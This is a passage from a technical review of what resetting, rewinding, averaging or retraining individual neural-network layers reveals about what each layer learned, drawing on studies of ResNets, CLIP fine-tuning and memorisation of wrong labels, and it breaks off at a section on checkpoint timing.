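*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that small adjustments to training that barely affect the test error drastically change many measures computed from the trained weights. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, switching from gradient descent with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate lowered one such measure, the path norm, from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Standard PAC-Bayes measures were also unstable across runs with nearly equal test errors. Criticality also comes from PAC-Bayes theory, so a modest change in learning rate might alter its ranking of nine networks, though its resistance to rescaling may protect it from part of this problem.

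For fine-tuned networks, Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, derived a PAC-Bayes bound whose main term is

the sum over layers of √(D_lᵀ H_l⁺ D_l / n).

Here D_l is the displacement from the pretrained weights, and H_l⁺ is the Hessian with its negative curvatures set to zero. For each layer, they take the largest value over the examples. Without these two adjustments, the product would be D_lᵀ H_l D_l, which is twice the curvature term in the second-order reset cost. Their measure therefore accounts for the direction in which each layer moved, whereas the noise in module criticality doesn't depend on that direction. The measure correlated well with generalization error across seven fine-tuning methods, which supports combining distance with curvature, though again for comparing networks rather than layers.

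Random noise may also understate how sensitive a layer is. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that single layers tolerate random noise better than movement toward another trained network. Testing only random directions could therefore make a valley seem wider than it is in the directions that matter. The sensitive layers in their ResNet18 coincided with those that Zhang and colleagues had found critical.

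*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for the worst direction in which to move a layer's weights. It scores each layer by the largest rise in loss on adversarial images that a change of up to a tenth of the weights' norm can cause. The score doesn't involve the initial weights. Zhu and colleagues took adversarially trained networks, fine-tuned only the lowest-scoring layer using ordinary images, and then mixed its old and new weights. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by around 1.5%, with no loss of resistance to adversarial images. In a ResNet18, fine-tuning a high-scoring layer instead gave the worst trade-off between accuracy and resistance. Unlike the ranking of nine architectures, this is a practical test of a score for individual layers.

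Vlaar and Frankle's results cast some doubt on the premise that networks generalize better when their layers can return easily to their initial weights. In their ResNet-18, training on fewer images, or without random flips and crops, lowered the barriers on the lines for single blocks but also lowered test accuracy. Giving the affected blocks a smaller initial learning rate removed the barriers, but accuracy again fell, substantially. They didn't add noise or compute criticality, so a network with high barriers could still have a low criticality score. These interventions would be a good test of the score because they change both the path back to the initial weights and the test accuracy without changing the architecture.

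## Does a harmless reset mean that the layer learned nothing?

A harmless reset doesn't mean that the layer learned nothing. The reset can be harmless because the other layers have learned enough to give the right answers without what this layer learned. The layer may still have learned something useful that the reset doesn't reveal.

A network with two weights can show this. Its output is (w₁ + w₂)x, where x is 1 or −1, and the sign of the output predicts the sign of x. Training moves both weights from 0 to 1. The margin is the output multiplied by the correct sign, so it is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when a right prediction's output is farther from 0. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and 2x.

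| Network | Accuracy | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights trained | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Either weight reset | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both weights reset | No prediction | 0 | 2 |

Both weights are ambient when judged by accuracy, but the network can't predict anything without at least one of them. Unlike accuracy, the margin reflects each weight's contribution, because it falls by 1 with each reset.

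In a standard example used by Mueller (2024) in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, where many units have similar effects. Some components also act only as backups, taking over when another fails. Disabling a backup alone changes nothing, because it wasn't contributing at the time.

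### Why the costs of separate resets don't add up

In the toy network, resetting one weight costs 0.5 in loss, but resetting both costs 2, not 1. The second-order formula for a single layer's reset cost extends to two layers, a and b. If the gradient is zero at the trained weights, then

joint reset cost ≈ ½ D_aᵀ H_aa D_a + ½ D_bᵀ H_bb D_b + D_aᵀ H_ab D_b.

The first two terms are the increases in loss from resetting each layer alone. In the third, H_ab is the block of the Hessian that describes how the slope of the loss in layer a changes as layer b's weights change. This cross term equals the increase from resetting both layers together minus the sum of the separate increases. In the toy network it is 1. Singh and colleagues derived the same kind of sum, with the same cross-layer blocks, for the barrier that appears when several layers of two networks are averaged.

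The cross term can also be negative. Suppose training had moved w₁ from 0 to 3 and w₂ from 0 to −1, which again gives an output of 2x. Resetting w₁ alone would raise the loss by 4.5 and resetting w₂ alone would raise it by 0.5, but resetting both would raise it by only 2. Resetting only w₁ is worse than resetting both because w₂ corrects for w₁'s overshoot, and it still subtracts x after w₁ is reset.

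The formula also limits how much a joint reset can raise the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no direction has negative curvature, so if resetting two layers separately raises the loss by R_a and R_b, resetting both raises it by at most (√R_a + √R_b)². If the separate increases are equal, the joint increase is at most four times either one. If both are zero, the joint increase is also zero, so the quadratic approximation cannot describe a pair of layers that are harmless to reset separately but ruinous to reset together.

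Cross-entropy can produce such a pair because it flattens once the network is confident. If training takes both toy weights to 5 instead of 1, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), resetting one weight raises the loss by 0.007 and resetting both raises it by 0.69, about a hundred times as much. Accuracy is even less sensitive to resets, since it doesn't change until the margin reaches zero.

### Resetting several layers at once

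Zhang and colleagues tested joint resets on a fully connected network with five layers of 256 units and a final classifier, trained on MNIST. They could reset any one layer above the first to its initial weights, but the network failed when they reset all of those layers together. Resetting two of every three layers worked slightly better. They could reset about half of the network together by choosing every other layer.

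Their ResNets on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. When the researchers reset all the residual blocks except the first in each stage, ResNet18 still performed fairly well, but the deeper networks did not. ResNet50 did a little better when they reset only blocks from stages 1 and 4, and better still when they reset every other block.

The successful groupings also contained fewer layers than the group that failed, which by itself would reduce the damage, but the number of layers isn't the whole explanation. Stages 1 and 4 of a standard ResNet50 hold six of its 16 blocks. Resetting every other block would affect about as many or more, yet it did less harm. A trained layer between two reset ones may limit how far the errors build up. The researchers tried only a few groupings and chose them knowing the single-layer results, so other sets of layers might do even better.

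This means that the parameter-counting bound introduced earlier can exclude the parameters in closer to half the layers, rather than those in every individually ambient layer.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the harm from removing several groups of layers together with the sum of the harm from removing each group alone. They studied language models, and they removed layers instead of resetting them. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, covering every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model). In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the combined harm and the sum averaged 21% of the combined harm with two groups removed and 50% with six.

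Removing two nearby non-critical groups did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This excess shrank as the distance between the groups grew, and it was almost zero beyond ten layers. Removing two critical groups did much less damage than the sum, because the first removal had already ruined the model. When four or more groups were removed, the best choice always spread the removals over two or three separate stretches of the network. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. This fits the advantage of alternating resets in the image networks.

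*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) attributes the failure of costs to add up to the altered inputs that later layers receive once an earlier one is gone. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this dependence directly. If g_i(h) is what layer i adds to its input h, then the part of a later layer j's output that exists only because of layer i is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

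They computed this for pairs of neighbouring layers. For larger groups, of up to six layers, they computed a corresponding quantity that excludes everything a smaller group could explain. In Pythia-410M, its size relative to the last layer's full output rose during training from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. It rose for every group size in all seven language models they studied. Deleting this joint component also raised perplexity more than deleting a random vector of the same length. Training evidently makes layers depend more on one another, so single-layer experiments miss more of how a trained network works than of how an untrained one does.

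### Freezing or removing the layers instead

A joint reset tests what a trained network needs. Zhang and colleagues also tested what a network needs in order to learn. They trained some ResNets with all the residual blocks except the first of each stage frozen at their initial weights, and others without those blocks.

| Task and network | Full network (%) | Blocks frozen (%) | Blocks removed (%) |
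|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The figures are test errors. The errors after removal are the same at every depth, presumably because removal reduces each ResNet to the same small network.

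In the ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, freezing the blocks added only 0.63 points of error, whereas jointly resetting the same blocks after normal training did much more harm. The task didn't require these blocks to learn, but once they had, the rest of the network depended on what they had learned. A harmful joint reset therefore doesn't show that the layers had to be trained, just as a harmless single reset doesn't show that they learned nothing.

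The frozen blocks also helped ResNet152 without learning. On ImageNet, its error was 5.75 points lower with the random blocks than without them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random projections, each followed by a nonlinear step, were needed to maintain accuracy. But in their ResNet50 results, freezing the blocks gave a higher error than removing them on both datasets. It isn't clear why random blocks would help only when there are many of them.

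Random weights can be useful in transformers too. In each attention layer, the query and key weights determine how much each word draws on the words before it. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze these weights at their initial values and trained the rest of the model. Log perplexity was 3.07 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.78 for a fully trained model, and 3.16 on educational web text, compared with 3.05. The frozen model also looked up values in a list with 97% accuracy. Its random weights still let attention vary with the input. When the researchers replaced attention with a fixed random pattern that ignored the input, accuracy on the lookup task fell to 11%.

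Leaving other parts untrained hurt performance more. With its fully connected layers frozen, a model memorized only 19% of a set of random associations that the fully trained model memorized completely. It had only half as many trainable parameters, but it also memorized less per trainable parameter.

If resetting a layer to its initial weights does no harm, this shows at most that the network can do without the changes training made to that layer's weights. The network may still depend on the layer itself.

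### Averaging one layer of two networks

When researchers average two trained networks, they also find layers that tolerate changes one at a time but not together. Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization, and found a barrier (a rise in loss) when they averaged all the layers but little or none when they averaged any single layer. This held for networks with different initial weights and for networks trained on different parts of the data. When they averaged progressively more layers, the middle layers created the barrier, not the first or last.

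Language models gave mostly similar results, but in a small GPT-like model, some early layers had barriers when the two copies started from different weights and trained at low learning rates. That model's last layer had a barrier as large as the whole network's when it shared its weights with the first layer. Smaller Pythia models also had sizeable barriers at the last layer.

For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, Adilova and colleagues proved that a single layer can't have a barrier of its own. Let W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ᴸ⁾ be the weights of one network, and replace layer k by a mixture of its weights with those of another network, W′⁽ᵏ⁾. The squared loss is

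L(α) = ‖Y − X W⁽¹⁾ … (αW⁽ᵏ⁾ + (1 − α)W′⁽ᵏ⁾) … W⁽ᴸ⁾‖².

Only one factor in the product depends on α, so the expression inside the norm has the form A + αB. The second derivative of ‖A + αB‖² is 2‖B‖², which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in α, and at every point of the line

L(α) ≤ αL(1) + (1 − α)L(0).

If two or more layers change at once, the product contains higher powers of α and the proof no longer works. The loss can then rise in the middle even when both ends are perfect.

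The theorem's guarantee is limited because the network at α = 0, which has one layer from the second network and all its other layers from the first, may perform badly. For example, the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² is zero at both (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5). Averaging both weights gives a loss of 0.32. Starting from (0.5, 2), averaging only the second weight gives 0.14, but averaging only the first gives 2.25. Convexity allows this higher loss because fully replacing the first weight gives a loss of 9, so the loss at the midpoint can be up to 4.5.

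Averaging several layers has no such limit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the loss barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large when they differ in more than one layer. The cause is the rescaling symmetry that also makes distances hard to compare. In the two-weight example, the solutions (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but their average has a loss of about 600.

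The averaged layers in these experiments had clearly learned, since both networks were fully trained, and the two versions of a layer may have ended training with very different weights. The networks still work after a change to one layer because the unchanged layers still constrain the output. The same can happen when a layer is reset to its initial weights, so a harmless reset doesn't show that the layer learned nothing.

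### Undoing an update and keeping only that update

Fine-tuning allows a more direct test of whether a layer learned anything useful. The experimenter can undo the changes in one part of the network, or keep those changes and undo all the others. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) did both with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network on classification tasks and left the text side fixed.

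Each block contains an attention layer followed by fully connected layers. The attention layer's query and key weights determine where in the image it takes information from, and its value and output (VO) weights determine what information it passes on. The researchers treated the VO weights of all six blocks as one group and the fully connected layers as another.

Reversion puts the selected weights back to their pretrained values and leaves the other updates in place. Its cost is the drop in accuracy from the fully tuned network. Retention keeps only the selected updates, and its success is the share of the gain that survives:

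recovery = (accuracy with only the selected updates − pretrained accuracy) / (fully tuned accuracy − pretrained accuracy).

In one task, the network had to recognize 13 financial patterns in synthetic charts. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on 780 test images from 13.59% to 98.46%. Reverting the VO updates did not change this accuracy, so these weights would count as ambient by the usual standard. But when Liao and colleagues kept the VO updates and reverted everything else, accuracy was 82.18%, a recovery of 0.808 of the gain from fine-tuning.

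| Task | Accuracy before and after tuning (%) | VO: reversion cost (points) | VO: recovery | Fully connected: reversion cost (points) | Fully connected: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.59 → 98.46 | 0.0 | 0.808 | 1.4 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 78.70 → 99.00 | 1.5 | 0.547 | 5.0 | 0.862 |
| Satellite images | 46.95 → 97.70 | 1.0 | 0.869 | 2.4 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 31.05 → 74.30 | 6.1 | 0.428 | 12.7 | 0.682 |
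| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.70 → 97.35 | 3.0 | 0.438 | 12.4 | 0.808 |

VO recovery ranged from 0.428 to 0.869. In every row the two recoveries add up to more than 1, so the groups can't simply have divided the gain between them. They also corrected many of the same mistakes. Of the 674 chart images that the pretrained network got wrong, it got 532 right both with the VO updates alone and with the fully connected updates alone. On aircraft, the hardest task, the overlap was only 25%. Some of the overlap may come from images that almost any tuning would get right.

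The researchers originally hypothesized that reverting the VO updates would lose at most five points, that keeping only those updates would recover at most a quarter of the gain, and that keeping only the fully connected updates would recover at least half. These results would have supported the simple explanation that an update does little if reverting it is harmless. But keeping only the VO updates recovered more than a quarter of the gain in all five settings, so the hypothesis failed.

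#### Random subsets

Liao and colleagues tested whether keeping any sizeable part of the updates would have done as well as keeping the VO group. In each setting, they kept ten random sets of individual weight changes in turn, each with as many changes per layer as the VO group (one sixth of the eligible weights), and measured how much of the improvement in loss each set recovered. The VO changes recovered more than any of the ten random sets in every setting, by 0.19 to 0.29 of the improvement on average.

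On the charts, the random sets of weights recovered about 0.555 of the improvement, compared with 0.745 for the VO weights, so useful changes were spread widely through the network. The comparison matched the number of weights but not the size of their changes, so it can't show whether the VO weights did better because of their function or because their updates were larger.

#### Margins

The margins resemble those of the toy network. Here the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Reverting the VO updates lowered the average margin in all five settings, by 0.98 to 2.94. On the charts, it fell from 7.58 to 6.06 while accuracy stayed the same.

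Cross-entropy didn't show the chart result either. Its measured change was −0.008, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A small change is expected at such high margins. If every image had the average margin and only one rival class, the fall in margin would raise the loss by only 0.002. Retention also looked weaker when measured by margin, since the VO updates alone recovered only 0.225 to 0.283 of the gain. They were enough to get many answers right, but by much smaller margins than the full network.

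#### The same directions in two networks

In a further experiment, the effect of removing parts of the VO updates depended on which other updates remained. The researchers matched directions in the VO updates to text descriptions and found task-related directions in 41 of the 96 attention heads tuned on charts. Removing these directions from the fully tuned network lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. In a network that kept little besides the VO updates, removing task-related directions reduced recovery by 0.366 more than removing random ones, a difference of about 31 points of accuracy.

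The gap is large, although the two procedures differed slightly and both also removed some of the pretrained weights along those directions. Removing the directions hardly hurt the network when the fully connected updates were in place, but hurt it badly when they were not. The contrast was weaker elsewhere, and the satellite images were the only case in which the removal met the researchers' criterion of destroying at least half of the recovery.

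The study has limits as evidence about layer resets. It covers one family of models and one tuning recipe, and the researchers chose the loss, margin and random-subset tests after seeing the accuracy results. In the study, a retained update also has a capable pretrained network around it. In a network trained from scratch, keeping only one layer's training would leave that layer among random ones, where even a very useful update might achieve nothing.

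### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A reset measures necessity, given that all the other layers keep their training. Let v(S) be the network's accuracy when the layers in the set S have their trained weights and the rest have their initial ones. Resetting layer l measures

v(all layers) − v(all layers except l),

while retention measures sufficiency, v(l alone) − v(no layers). In the toy network the first is zero for both weights. The second is 50 points, if a network with no prediction guesses at random. Two layers are redundant when either can do without the other's training but the network can't do without both. Only a joint reset or a retention test can reveal this.

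Testing every combination is rarely possible. A network with D layers has 2ᴰ combinations of trained and initial layers, and resetting one layer at a time tests only D of them. For the 46 residual blocks of a ResNet152 that count toward the averages given earlier, single resets test 46 of about 70 trillion combinations.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restores the most-changed weights of fine-tuned language models to their pretrained values, and concludes that many updates don't contribute to performance and may even harm it. If performance improves after an update is reverted, that is good evidence that the update was harmful in that model. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that an update contributed nothing, because performance in the chart experiment also stayed the same after reverting updates that could supply most of the gain by themselves.

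*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that showing a set of components to be sufficient for a behaviour doesn't establish that it is *the* mechanism, since other sets may also be sufficient. The VO updates could support most of the chart task, but so could the fully connected updates, and neither result shows where the fully tuned network performs the recognition.

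The fully connected MNIST network could do without the training of any one layer above the first. But resetting all of those layers together leaves only the first layer's training, and that was not sufficient. The upper layers had therefore learned something the network needed, unless the failure came from a mismatch between trained and untrained layers.

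## Does a harmful reset mean that the layer holds what was learned?

A harmful reset doesn't by itself show that the layer held what the network had learned. Training fits the layers to one another, so later layers may fail only because the reset layer's outputs now have a different scale or arrangement. The network can then perform at chance even if the untouched layers still contain the information it needs.

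Suppose a layer has one unit that is active for cats and another that is active for dogs, and the classifier above it uses them to get every answer right. Swapping the two units' weights reduces accuracy from 100% to zero, although the layer still separates cats from dogs perfectly. Swapping the classifier's two inputs as well makes every answer right again, because the first swap lost no information.

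Separately trained networks differ from one another in a similar way. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) fed the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network's lower layers into the upper layers of another, which had started from different random weights. The two parts were joined by a small trained layer that only remixes the channels at each image position. The combined networks lost almost no accuracy, wherever the join was. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), networks that share the first part of their training don't need the connecting layer, presumably because they settled on the same arrangement before they separated.

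Differences in the scale of activations can also cause problems. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) reports that the original way of training connecting layers was prone to failure when the activations on the two sides had very different means and variances. A high error rate also doesn't show that information is missing. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that classified new images badly because they had memorized wrong labels. The outputs of their intermediate layers still contained enough information to classify new images well, without any change to the trained weights.

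### Layers that depend on each other's particular values

The small MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues still works when its upper layers are reset to their own initial weights, but not when they are given new random ones. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from the images, so the extra damage from the new ones must come from a mismatch with the other layers.

Fresh weights are also farther from the trained weights than the initial weights are. If a layer's initial and trained weights have the same length and a cosine distance of 0.1, re-initialization moves the layer by 0.45 times that length, and re-randomization moves it by about 1.41 times. The other layers may therefore depend on the exact initial values, or they may tolerate any values close enough to the trained ones.

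The comparison helps only with layers that survive re-initialization. The first layer of the MNIST network fails under both kinds of reset, which could be due to lost learning, a mismatch or both.

Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, measured how layers adapt to each other. Lee trained five-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, using AdamW for 512 networks and a second algorithm for another 512. At many points in training, Lee copied a network, perturbed the weights of one layer in the copy, and trained the copy and the original side by side. Lee measured every other layer's response as the difference in its stable rank between the two networks. Early in training, the responses were weak and had no consistent order. Later, the perturbed layer's neighbours responded most and layers three steps away responded least. This held in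 almost every network trained with AdamW and in more than 90% of those trained with the other algorithm.

Lee connects this to neighbouring layers lining up, so that the patterns one layer outputs most strongly become the ones the next layer amplifies most. Resetting a layer to weights from before they lined up would leave the next layer amplifying patterns that are now weak in its input. That would be a concrete mismatch, although Lee's experiment pushed layers and let the others retrain, whereas a reset gives the others no chance to adapt.

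### Where do networks store wrong labels?

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found a way to test whether the other layers still hold the information after a reset. To find out whether networks memorize odd training examples in their last few layers, as earlier work had suggested, they gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. Nothing else in the data reveals these labels, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them. A network with 80% test accuracy that had never seen the wrong labels would match them only about 2% of the time.

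The researchers used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small image transformer for 50 epochs each, with three random seeds for the ResNets. In every layer, the mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradient's size as all the correctly labelled ones together, so the influence of the wrong labels was not concentrated in any one layer.

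They then rewound one layer at a time, or one group of layers in the larger networks. Accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, had stayed below 20% until epoch 30. Yet rewinding the final layers to earlier checkpoints had little effect on this accuracy. The layers that mattered varied with the architecture and the task. In the ResNet-50, stage 3 mattered most on CIFAR-10 and stage 4 on MNIST.

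These layers were also the ones the network needed for correctly labelled images. Rewinding them might have erased memorized labels, or it might just have broken the network. Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining step:

1. Return one layer of the finished network to its initial weights.
2. Freeze the weights of all the other layers.
3. Train the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only.
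4. Measure how often the network gives the mislabelled images their wrong labels.

For most layers of the ResNet-9, including the last few, accuracy on the wrong labels returned to nearly 100%. The reset layer was retrained without those labels, so the frozen layers must have held the information. Retraining only made the reset layer compatible with them again. Maini and colleagues call such a layer redundant for memorization, though its original weights may also have held a copy of the information.

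If accuracy on the wrong labels doesn't return, that proves much less. Many settings of a layer may classify the correctly labelled images equally well, but only some give the frozen layers what they need to reproduce the wrong labels, and retraining can end at one that doesn't. When the researchers retrained layer 5 of the ResNet-9 on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% and then fell below 10%. The final figure alone would suggest that layer 5 held the labels, but the peak shows that the other layers held most of them. Picking the best of 20 epochs can't explain the peak, because chance alone wouldn't match 70% of about 6,000 random labels in any of them.

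They repeated the test with every label correct, on unusual images that networks usually get wrong unless trained on them. When they retrained any layer on the typical images alone, the network still reached full accuracy on the unusual ones at some point during the retraining.

#### A few channels in many layers

Maini and colleagues also switched off the most important units (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one until the network's prediction for a given image changed. In the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they had to switch off 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units were spread over several layers, which were mostly the same for both kinds of image.

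A training method called example-tied dropout can confine memorization to chosen units. It keeps some units always active and activates others only for particular training images. Switching off the image-specific units after training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. This result doesn't show that ordinary training also confines memorization to particular units.

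### Evidence for the last layers

The finding that memorization is spread out conflicts with an earlier rewinding experiment. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, randomly permuted some of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs, until it had memorized them. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer undid the memorization. The rewound network reached more than 90% of the best test accuracy from any point in training, even though its three final fully connected layers kept their trained weights.

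This is stronger evidence than an ordinary harmful reset, because a mismatch alone should have lowered test accuracy too. But memorized labels may be easier to destroy. If they depend on a third as many units as other answers do, almost any disturbance might remove them first, wherever the network stores them. Moving the layer's weights the same distance in a random direction would test this. Retraining the layer on correctly labelled images would show whether the other layers still held the wrong labels.

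The two studies also differ in many ways that could matter. Stephenson and colleagues used ten times as many classes as Maini and colleagues and trained for 20 times as many epochs. They judged success by test accuracy, not by accuracy on the wrong labels.

The question is still open. *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* calls the published findings on where memorization happens contradictory. It uses stitching to compare the layers of a network trained on partly wrong labels with those of a network trained on correct labels.

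In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) found that memorization was spread over many layers of language models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong, using three seeds. For the retraining test, they reset layers to their pretrained weights and trained them on correctly labelled examples for five epochs. They also swapped in layers from a copy of the model fine-tuned on the correct labels.

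They scaled the results so that changing all 12 layers gives a memorization error of 100%. Changing any single layer gave an error of less than 15% for most combinations of model and task. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change seven to ten layers to undo the memorization fully. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, though later layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalized better.

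The swaps are informative because they caused hardly any mismatch between layers. Both copies had started from the same pretrained weights, and the mixed models misclassified only 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples on average. So when a swap did remove memorized wrong labels, general damage to the network was an unlikely cause. On balance, this supports Maini and colleagues' claim that single layers are mostly unnecessary for memorization, but the disagreement over VGG-16 suggests that whether this holds depends on the network and the task.

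An experimenter can also replace a layer's activations without changing any weights. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a model that had memorized wrong answers to some addition problems. The researchers ran the same problems through a checkpoint from before the memorization and inserted its activations into the fully connected part of each layer in the final model. This removed most of the memorized errors and only slightly affected other problems. As a control, they inserted activations from a different mislabelled problem to see how much the model depended on each layer.

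### Controls for a reset experiment

#### Recompute the normalization statistics

An experimenter can correct batch normalization's stored means and spreads after a reset by freezing all the weights and running training images through the network without their labels. The new values replace the stored ones layer by layer, starting nearest the input, because each layer's statistics depend on those of the layers before it. Any damage this removes came from faulty rescaling, but the rest may still come from a mismatch, since the correction adjusts each channel's scale and average but not the arrangement of the channels.

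Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, recomputed these statistics whenever they gave a layer random weights. Maini and colleagues let the averages update during retraining, so their results can't separate the benefit of new averages from that of new weights. A limited search found no layer reset experiment that reports this correction by itself.

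#### Move the layer equally far in a random direction

Moving a layer's trained weights the same distance as the reset does, but in a random direction, shows how much damage any change of that size would do. Just adding random numbers to the trained weights is a poor comparison, because it also makes the weights larger. If a layer's initial and trained weights are equally long and at right angles, the reset leaves the length unchanged, while adding a random displacement of the same size makes the weights about 1.73 times as long.

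The same search found no layer reset with a control that avoids this problem, so the following control is a suggestion. The initial weights are the sum of a part that points along the trained weights and a remainder at right angles to them. The control keeps the first part and replaces the remainder with a random vector of the same length that is also at right angles to the trained weights. The new weights have the same length as the initial ones and are as far from the trained weights as the initial ones are.

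The experimenter would then compare several such draws with the real reset. If both do similar damage, there is no evidence that undoing this layer's training is worse than any other change of that size. If the real reset does much more damage, the direction in which the layer trained matters. If it does much less, the network depends on something in the initial values that the random values lack.

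Some published experiments are similar. Lee changed each layer's weights in the AdamW networks by 10% of their norm, but in a chosen direction. Kim and Lim compared deleting part of a layer's output with deleting a random vector of the same norm, which controls for the size of a change in activations rather than weights.

#### Retrain the reset layer briefly

Retraining can repair a mismatch, but it can also reteach the layer what the reset removed. Maini and colleagues, and later Dankers and Titov, avoided this by leaving the wrong labels out of the retraining data. Researchers can't do the same to find where a network learned to recognize digits in general, because any useful set of digits would reteach the layer that skill.

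For comparison, one could train the same layer for equally long in a network whose other layers are all at their initial weights, to see how much it can learn without other trained layers. If it does far better in the trained network, the other layers probably supply much of what the network needs.

#### Repeat the experiment with several seeds

The outcome of a reset depends on the initial weights, so the test should be repeated on several networks trained from different seeds. Stephenson and colleagues used ten seeds. Re-randomization also requires several fresh draws of weights for each trained network, since a single draw could be unusually good or bad.

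#### Test the method where the answer is known

Dankers and Titov trained models on two tasks at once. Training on one task could change every layer, but training on the other, which had wrong labels, could change only two chosen layers. Swapping and retraining identified those two layers almost perfectly. Two other methods, one based on gradients and the other on classifiers trained on a layer's activations, ranked one of the two layers first only a little over 60% of the time. Dankers and Titov caution that the setup favours methods that change whole layers, and that swapping and retraining are better at ruling layers out than at showing which ones are crucial.

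### Copying one property of the trained weights

If a layer does hold something the network needs, it might be in only one property of its weights. A weight matrix can be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of V are the input patterns that the layer responds to, the columns of U are the output patterns it produces, and Σ contains the singular values, which set the strength of each response. Spiridonov and colleagues gave layers random weights and then copied one property at a time from the trained layer, such as U and V together or only Σ.

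They did this in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each layer, they measured recoverability, the share of the variation in the layer's input that a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. Recoverability is 1 if the decoder reconstructs everything. The table gives the change in recoverability from a fully random layer, averaged over layers.

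| Property copied onto random weights | Direction of change | Change in ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors (U and V) | Up in 11 of 13 networks | +0.035 |
| Singular values (Σ) | Down in 13 of 13 | −0.021 |
| How often each output is active | Down in 13 of 13 | −0.022 |
| Normalization scale and shift | Down in 9 of 10 | −0.019 |
| All trained weights | Down in 10 of 13 | −0.003 |

The tiny overall change in ResNet50 results from larger effects that nearly cancel out. A trained layer can therefore be almost the same as a random one on a single measure yet differ from it in several ways. The effect of the singular values came from their relative sizes. In the three networks where the researchers rescaled the weights to the overall size of the random ones, recoverability barely changed.

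No single property accounted for the difference between trained and random layers in every network. In five of the nine ImageNet networks, Spiridonov and colleagues found a property that removed at least half of the squared difference, their threshold for success. This property was output activity in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the normalization parameters in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and the singular vectors in MobileNetV2. Because they tried up to eight candidates per network, they treat meeting the threshold as consistent with a property explaining the difference, not as proof that it does.

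The experiment also cannot show which property carries what the network learned about its task, because recoverability is not a measure of classification accuracy. A good classifier should discard details that don't help it distinguish cats from dogs, and most of the trained networks did pass on less of their input than they would have with random weights.

An experimenter could reset a layer, make the same transplants, such as restoring its trained singular vectors but keeping its initial singular values, and then measure test accuracy. If accuracy returned, the reason would be unclear, because U and V together restore both the patterns that the layer detects and the arrangement of outputs that the next layer was trained on. Copying only V and then training a small connecting layer above the reset layer would come closer to separating these two effects.

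## Can resets to earlier checkpoints show when each layer learned?

Resets to earlier checkpoints can only partly show when each layer learned. Rewinding a layer to one checkpoint after another shows the earliest checkpoint at which its weights work well enough in the finished network. The layer may have learned before or after that point, because the other layers kept changing too.

### Reading along the checkpoint axis

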